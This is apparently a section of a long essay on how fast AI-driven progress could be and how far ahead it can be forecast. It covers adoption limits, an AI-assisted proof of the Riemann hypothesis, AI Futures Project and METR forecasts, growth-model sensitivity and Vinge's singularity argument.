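People also have to adopt new technology before it has much effect. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI could transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. They link the prediction of a century of progress in a decade to a view they call technological determinism, in which superintelligence removes every obstacle between an invention and its effects.

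Some evidence supports their view. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. Narayanan also points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all of the code at many companies. Those companies release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify well, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks.

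The business professor Ethan Mollick reports a similar pattern in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), based on what executives have told him. He writes that almost every company he hears about has a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. This has led to infighting and confusion about how to coordinate the work, but no company-wide boom. These are anecdotes from companies that adopted AI aggressively, but they suggest that even a hundredfold productivity gain in a small team can have little effect on a large organisation's overall output.

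MacAskill and Moorhouse could answer that their claim is about inventions, not everyday life, because they count a scientific breakthrough as technological progress even if nobody uses it yet. A world with a century's worth of new discoveries, most of them still unused, would be consistent with both positions. It could also be dangerous, because a single user could do harm with a new weapon even if nobody else adopted it.

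The calculation measures progress by productivity, which rises only when businesses put inventions to use. The historical link between research effort and productivity already includes the usual delays in adoption. If inventions arrived ten times faster but adoption didn't speed up, productivity would lag behind invention, and the calculation would overstate how much progress people experienced.

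A stronger reply is that organisations can change, especially when they have a lot to gain. Binder argues that a country that allowed automated industry would soon become far richer than one that didn't, so "someone would say yes". He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled employees than like cars or railways, because a capable AI could learn an existing job without the company having to redesign it. Founders could also build new companies around teams like those Mollick describes, with no existing departments to resist the change.

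Kapoor and colleagues partly agree that the obstacles can change. They criticise people who end the discussion with "clinical trials take years", and ask whether computer simulation or better regulation could make drug testing faster. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also limits his view of AI as a normal technology to a world without a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement might cause. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly institutions would adapt under pressure. Binder treats a few years of delay as unimportant, which is reasonable if the question is whether automation happens at all, but a five-year delay would take up half of the decade in which the century of progress is supposed to happen.

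### The example of mathematics

A recent proof in mathematics shows how fast a field can move when few of these obstacles apply. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the code people had ever written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

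Mollick notes that betting markets had pointed to a proof in 2035, and that one leading mathematician had estimated 2050 at the earliest. The proof came weeks later. This is strong evidence that AI can do research at the highest level, and that well-informed people can badly overestimate how long that will take. It doesn't show how much faster mathematics is moving, since one famous problem may be solved early for reasons that don't apply to the next.

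The speed depended on a quick, reliable check that lets an AI system discard its failed attempts. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows logically from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Experts still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove, but they don't have to check millions of steps by eye. Simulations can also give quick answers in chemistry and materials science, but people have to compare those answers with the real world before relying on them.

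AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents conduct AI research and write papers, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Newer models may narrow it, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives little reason to expect a similar leap in fields where experts disagree about what counts as success or have to wait years to learn whether they achieved it.

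MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could add up to a century's worth overall, even if other fields moved slowly. However, they acknowledge in a footnote that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive. Agriculture once employed a large share of American workers and now, after huge gains in productivity, produces less than 1% of the country's GDP. Mathematical proofs could become similarly abundant. Further gains in mathematics would then add little to overall productivity, which would depend increasingly on fields that still needed slow experiments.

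## How fast do Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters expect it to go?

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027, and that AI progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. He gave this forecast in a November conversation with Ege Erdil that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of such an acceleration within three years at only 10 to 20%.

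Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a refusal that could have cost him millions of dollars in equity. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI. He had already written one forecast in 2021, an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he said he had meant to continue that story through to superintelligence but deleted the last chapter, because there was too much uncertainty once the story reached 2027 and AI began to automate research.

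The project's members forecast by writing scenarios, in which they describe one period in detail, then the most plausible next period, and so on. They also build mathematical models. Each forecaster chooses values for the inputs, runs the model, and adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for such AI to arrive, but their medians were later. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and some of his co-authors' medians were in the early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat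 it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

A supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long the explosion would take. It starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that can code as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do the whole job of the best human researcher. The forecast also requires an SAR to work 30 times as fast and run in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. The last two milestones are a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better still, and artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task.

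Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, and how much AI would speed them up. They assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
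|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

At five times the human pace, four years of work would take almost ten months. In their simulation, the first gap takes about four months because the pace rises towards 25 times as the AI improves. The second gap also takes about four months, and the third about two.

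The range around these medians is very wide, with the 80% interval for superintelligence running from June 2027 to after 2100. A few FutureSearch forecasters gave longer medians of nearly seven months for the first gap and a year for the second.

### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding itself about a hundred times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They therefore estimated the overall speedup from several smaller gains. A company could move its chips to whichever project was most promising (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2) and get more out of each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). Identical copies of one AI might share blind spots, which would reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Together these gave an overall speedup of 5.8 times, and they settled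 on 5.

For an SAR, the same kind of calculation gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected as too high in favor of a second method. If every researcher worked 30 times as fast, each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Based on informal polls, they guessed that this would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, for a speed-up of about 7 instead of 30. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. Shared blind spots then roughly halve the total, to 26. A third method, based on a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, gave 24.

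The near agreement between the two methods is less reassuring because both use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends. The failure of the first method also casts doubt on the superhuman coder's estimated speed-up of 5, which depends on the same method. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this as a reason to lower the estimate, and call the 5 "just a guess".

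The human-only times are even less certain. To get 19 years, they assumed that ten years' worth of research would have produced an AI as good as the median researcher at a leading company, and that people alone would need five more years to turn it into an SAR. Total research would then have grown by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so total research has to grow by half twice more:

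15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If people needed ten years for the first step instead of five, the same formula would give 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years, and the second gap would take most of a year instead of four months.

The five-year case implies that each doubling of total research doubles the speed-up about four times. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which measure gains in software quality, ranged from about 1 to 2. The comparison is rough because the two quantities differ, but it suggests that the forecast assumes unusually high returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher figure by giving more weight to jumps in the quality of AI researchers.

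### What does Kokotajlo say about compressed progress?

The human-only times add up to 118 years, compared with 13 months in the forecast. That is roughly a century of progress in a year, but only in AI software. Progress over those 118 years would also be slower than it has actually been, because the estimates assume a fixed research staff and stock of chips, and both have grown rapidly. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI progress as a whole to speed up only about half as much as software progress.

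Kokotajlo was more direct in his conversation with Ege Erdil, who described a software explosion as perhaps "10 years of progress in six months", a factor of 20. Kokotajlo replied that progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot, "as Ege was describing", though he was uncertain. Here, too, he was talking about progress in AI. The claim that technology in general could advance by a century in a decade comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Kokotajlo's multipliers can't be converted into a rate for technology in general.

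In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo said that most people would still be doing their jobs much as before when AI became superintelligent inside AI companies. The physical economy would change only after that. He guessed that superintelligent managers could transform it about five times as fast as countries have transformed their economies in wartime.

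Kokotajlo's wartime examples are American car factories that switched to making aircraft in the Second World War, and Ukraine, which by his estimate went from making a few hundred drones a year to several million. The factor of five comes from comparing managers. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, then a superintelligence should be able to do it at least twice as fast as Musk.

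When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised regulation and lobbying as obstacles, he answered that wartime economies faced them too. That reply is fair if governments feel the same urgency, which he expects because of competition between the United States and China. But his examples show how quickly factories can make more of something engineers already know how to design, so they are better evidence for fast industrial growth than for a century's worth of new inventions.

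### Later, then sooner

In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his dates later, and in 2026 he moved them earlier. In the 80,000 Hours interview, his median for human-level general AI was 2029. The later date came mainly from a better forecasting model, but he also cited two studies by METR. One found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every six months, which gave him a trend to extrapolate. The other was the trial in which AI tools slowed developers down, though the developers believed the tools had sped them up. He reasoned that if AI was barely speeding up research yet, a large acceleration was probably further away.

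In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. The project now called this milestone the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median |
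|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists several reasons for the April change. New models had continued METR's trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from ones that take a person three years to ones that take a year. Events also seemed to be following *AI 2027* at about 65% of its pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

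By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in task length, because nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the time until full automation is

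*d* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

where *U*₀ is the uplift today, *U*₁ is the uplift at full automation and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. If the uplift in August was really only 1.2, the top of the range in a recent METR study, the same formula gives May 2029.

The full model gave him an earlier date than this formula, partly because the doubling time shortens as AI automates more of the work. He was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They began to simulate the training run that each software improvement needs, which made the takeoffs they predicted somewhat slower.

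The forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, whereas Lifland didn't reach 90% until 2070. Lifland had added time for data shortages and unnoticed mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, suggested that unreliable or misaligned AI could become the main obstacle to handing over the work.

### The November 2026 update

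METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the project's forecasters say that an SAR will likely arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The definition of an SAR is also looser than in 2025, because a company now only has to prefer its AI researchers to the best human team working without AI.

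They calculated from METR's report that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. By this measure, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
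| Extend the uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

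The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The second method's date could instead be too early if the staff reports are inflated. Several of the methods rely on data about one company, Anthropic, so an error in those data could shift all their dates in the same direction.

The February date is the least convincing. The forecasters obtained it by keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. The model gave such a speed-up a very low probability, so these were unusual runs from a model that had just failed. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because this implied slower growth than in most of those runs. The forecasters investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

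Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He agrees that forecasts should have moved sooner, but worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He also asks why they needed METR to persuade them of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### Other forecasts

In 2023, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to 100%. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a 10% chance of less than three months, 25% of less than a year, 50% of less than three years and 80% of less than ten. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. He expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so AI would already be improving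 quickly by the time it could do 20% of cognitive tasks. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a takeoff of a few years was a serious forecast before any of the recent evidence.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down (interview in Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). His main reason is that AI is taking over its own development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour. He says it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

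Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. METR's report influenced him, as did AI's progress in mathematics, from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem three years later.

Experts and superforecasters polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expect much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their median dates for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation: 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming this happens within the century.

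| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 50% chance of under three years | Human-level general AI by 2100 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | From superhuman coder to superintelligence | About a year | Superhuman coder in March 2027, no growth in training compute |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens this century |
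| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Companies don't slow down |
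| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) | None stated |

### Why the forecasts differ

These forecasts depend heavily on when they were made. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. Lifland's forecast moved further. In August his median for full coding automation alone was January 2030, but by November he expected AI to surpass human teams at all of AI research in 2027. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might also give earlier dates now, since they answered before METR's report and the autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics. But new evidence probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the panel and the project, because even in April, when the panel was answering, Lifland expected an Automated Coder in mid-2030.

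Different milestones can hardly explain a gap of about twenty years between the forecasts. An SAR only has to be good at AI research, so it should arrive before AI that can do every office job. That is why the AI Futures Project calls an SAR likely in 2027 but is less sure about TED-AI. The panel's milestone, however, isn't clearly harder than TED-AI. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but AI would have to beat only 90th-percentile professionals, while TED-AI has to beat the top experts.

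Most of the remaining disagreement is probably about takeoff speed, or how quickly the broad milestones follow the narrow ones. Someone could accept that an SAR will arrive in 2027 and still expect office work to need people in 2040, if harder problems or a shortage of compute soon slowed the feedback loop. Erdil and Kokotajlo spoke on the same day with the same evidence available, and Erdil named the software feedback loop as their main disagreement. Their probabilities differ less than their dates suggest. Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI better than any human expert will arrive before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo's median therefore falls before 2029, whereas Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

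## How far ahead could anyone predict?

A large acceleration would reduce how far ahead anyone could make useful forecasts, for three reasons. More change would fit into each calendar year. Small errors in estimating the rate of acceleration would produce large errors in predicted dates. AI systems might also make plans and discoveries that no human forecaster could have modelled.

### More change in each year

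Suppose a forecaster can usefully predict about ten years of technological progress at its ordinary pace. If progress becomes 10 times faster, the same amount takes one year, so the forecaster can predict only one year ahead. If it becomes 100 times faster, the forecaster can predict only about five weeks ahead.

This applies only to forecasts that depend on technology. Election dates would stay as predictable as before, and so would the number of people who turn 65 in 2036, unless medicine changed a great deal before then.

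Even at the current pace of progress, forecasts of AI's abilities can quickly become outdated. METR defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. On 14 January 2026, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted what the best would be by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that by early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and that her forecast already looked much too conservative to her.

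Fast progress lets forecasters find out sooner that they are wrong. Cotra had ten months left to revise her forecast. But a quick correction is of little use to someone who has already committed to a five-year plan.

### Small errors about acceleration

The growth model for fully automated AI research shows how sensitive dates can be. In that model, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to *A*^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra research labour helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress becomes ten times faster after

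0.9 × 4.5 / (1 − 2^−(λ−β)) months

The table gives the result for three values of λ − β.

| λ − β | Pace after six months | Time until the pace is ten times higher | Further time until it is a hundred times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.39 | 1.5 times | 17 months | 7 weeks |
| 0.8 | 2.3 times | 9.5 months | 4 weeks |

Chan and colleagues work through the case in the middle row. With β at 1.01, the three rows correspond to returns to research effort, *r*, of about 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8. All three values lie inside the 90% interval that Ho and Whitfill published for each of the three AI subfields they studied. Two of those intervals also extend below 1, where the feedback loop never produces a tenfold pace.

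A modest error is enough to move from one row to another. If λ is 1.40 but β is 1.30 instead of 1.01, the wait is five years instead of 17 months. Lowering λ − β also changes the wait more than raising it does. A drop from 0.39 to 0.1 adds more than three and a half years, while a rise to 0.8 saves less than eight months. If the three cases were equally likely, the average wait would be 29 months, which isn't close to any of them.

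Early measurements would be of limited help. After six months, the pace would have risen 1.1-fold, 1.5-fold or 2.3-fold, depending on the scenario. When METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up over the past year, reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. With a measurement that imprecise, a forecaster could hardly distinguish a five-year wait from a ten-month one, and in the fastest case only three and a half months would remain. The model also leaves out compute shortages and the time training runs take, so the real uncertainty is larger.

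Better evidence can narrow one part of the forecast and leave another uncertain. Tom Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before METR's report on Anthropic (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). But he is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, and says it "still could go either way". He thinks the doubled pace rules out the most extreme claims about compute, on which extra research labour achieves little unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't rule out a compute shortage that begins to matter later, or the possibility that many new algorithms work well only in ever larger training runs.

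Cotra calculated from the same report that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her result is compatible with Davidson's view, because he thinks it is still an open question whether the acceleration compounds.

### How good have the forecasts been?

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that its measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, so such figures depend partly on the averaging method.

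The errors went in both directions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Forecasters in a separate survey on AI in 2025 also erred in both directions. They expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

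Progress at 65 to 75% of the predicted pace is a respectable result for a forecast about an unusually fast-moving technology, but it still moves the dates a long way. At the 65% pace, Lifland and Kokotajlo's takeoff dates were late 2027 to mid-2029, which became mid-2028 to mid-2030 once they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff. At 75%, before that adjustment, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to November 2028. The grading covers only 2025, when AI was adding little to AI research, so it couldn't test the scenario's predictions about the explosion itself.

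In February, AI's contribution to AI research was one of the areas where reality was behind the scenario. By November, reality seemed to be ahead. METR's report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of that at under 4%.

A miss like that could mean that the model was wrong, that something unlikely happened, or that METR's central estimate is too high. METR's staff wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24, and the model would have missed by far less. But errors in the model probably explain part of the miss, because its developers had other evidence of faster progress and also changed their own forecasts.

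Forecasters have overestimated AI progress as well as underestimated it. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, and such progress could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. His estimate for 2026 was then too low. Anyone who responded to the slower-than-expected progress in 2025 by moving all their dates later would have had to move them earlier again within a year, as Kokotajlo did.

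### Agreement about AI, disagreement about its effects

Even if people could forecast AI progress perfectly, they would still disagree about how it would affect the world. METR (2025) ran a pilot study of this problem with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. This would require effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

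The specialists' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% respectively, so this evidence would remove most of their disagreement about acceleration. High scores on day-long tasks would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

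The two groups disagreed far more about society. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The specialists' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had sped up tenfold. The specialists generally thought even a threefold acceleration would imply human-level general AI, which they expected to change energy use massively. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such a change.

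Eighteen people are too few to represent anyone else, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians are fragile. But the pattern fits the distinction between the AI clock and the other two. Better tests of AI could quite quickly narrow disagreement about AI progress, but the disagreement about its effects is over factories, power plants and governments, which those tests reveal little about.

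### Harder to measure

Forecasters also need to know what AI can do now. METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

One cause is a shortage of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. The low end is barely above the previous best model's five hours, and the high end is well beyond what Cotra had thought likely by the end of the year. Harder tasks take people so long that researchers often have to estimate the time instead of measuring it.

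These errors affect the trend less than they affect the estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts predicted dates by about five months. Using the wrong doubling time can shift them much more. Chan and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months for the earlier trend and three months for the period since 2024. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a person six months in about September 2027 at the three-month rate, and in about October 2029 at the seven-month rate.

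A more serious difficulty is that the tasks may leave out much of what researchers do. METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models' judgement improves more slowly than their coding, a trend fitted to coding tasks could continue and still give the wrong date for full automation.

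Productivity has become harder to measure too. The obvious method is to time developers with and without AI, but METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures productivity well. In METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each used a randomly assigned AI model and had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fixing the task avoids the problem of parallel work, but the study covers only one task, and AI is strongest at tasks like this one, with a clear measure of success.

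### Vinge's claim

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a more radical claim, that prediction would fail altogether once machines were more intelligent than people. He first published it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he predicted that human history would reach a turning point as hard to see into as the centre of a black hole, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He added that the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible.

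In a 2001 interview, also quoted in that entry, Vinge traced an earlier version of the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had thought that technological progress itself would make the future unknowable. Vinge thought the cause would be that "the creative impetus would not be from us", rather than speed alone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind thinks in ways that people can't. He doubted that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran.

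His claim requires strong superhumanity, because only that would put the future beyond understanding in principle. People could follow the reasoning of a merely faster mind if they had enough time, so the difficulty would be the ordinary one of too much change in too short a period.

Even then, a great deal could remain predictable. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if it wasn't coming, people should see improvements in computer hardware level off in the early 2000s. In a 2005 talk, he presented the Singularity as one of several scenarios, though the most likely of those that weren't disasters. His claim of unpredictability applies to what happens after the Singularity, and he never treated its timing as unknowable.

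People can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A chess amateur can't guess a grandmaster's next ten moves but can be quite sure who will win. Likewise, someone can know which theorem a long formal proof has to establish without foreseeing any of its steps, and ordinary software can check those steps.

These predictions work because people know the goal. The grandmaster wants to win, and the proof has to end in a particular theorem. If people don't know what a superhuman system is trying to achieve, they can't predict its methods or the result. Vinge's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is most convincing for specific inventions and strategies, and for any system whose aims people don't know.

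### What could stay predictable

Physical limits are the most secure basis for prediction. Chips can run only so fast, some problems have to be solved in order, and growth can't become infinite, as it does in the simplest models. But most of these limits are far away. A planner can infer from them that acceleration must end, but not whether it will end before causing serious trouble.

The order in which AI abilities arrive is probably easier to predict than their dates. AI should become superhuman at checkable work, such as mathematics, before it becomes superhuman at everything. Chan and colleagues also expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because that research is digital, has many clear measures of success and is familiar to them. *AI 2027* provides some evidence that order is easier to predict than timing. Most of its qualitative predictions for 2025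 were on pace, although progress on its quantitative predictions was slower than forecast. For example, it correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users while coding agents became valuable. However, its authors graded the predictions themselves, and qualitative predictions are easier to meet than quantitative ones.

A forecast of the order in which developments will arrive can be useful even without dates. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If that is right, the danger will come before the protection whether the relevant AI arrives in 2027 or 2037, so planners can already work on vaccine manufacturing and distribution.

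The minimum length of a known delay is also predictable. A clinical trial that has to follow patients for three years can't finish sooner, and a required notice period stays the same until someone changes the rule. Governments can shorten some delays in an emergency, so a planner needs to know which ones depend on law and which on biology or construction.

### Plans without a date

Planners can tie a measure to an event instead of a date. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence about benefits and risks emerges. This works only if there is enough time between the event and the danger to put the measure in place.

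The growth model shows how little time that could leave. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and people need it before AI progress is ten times faster.

| λ − β | Time left if work starts at full automation | Time left if work starts once the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 years | 27 months |
| 0.39 | 17 months | 8 months |
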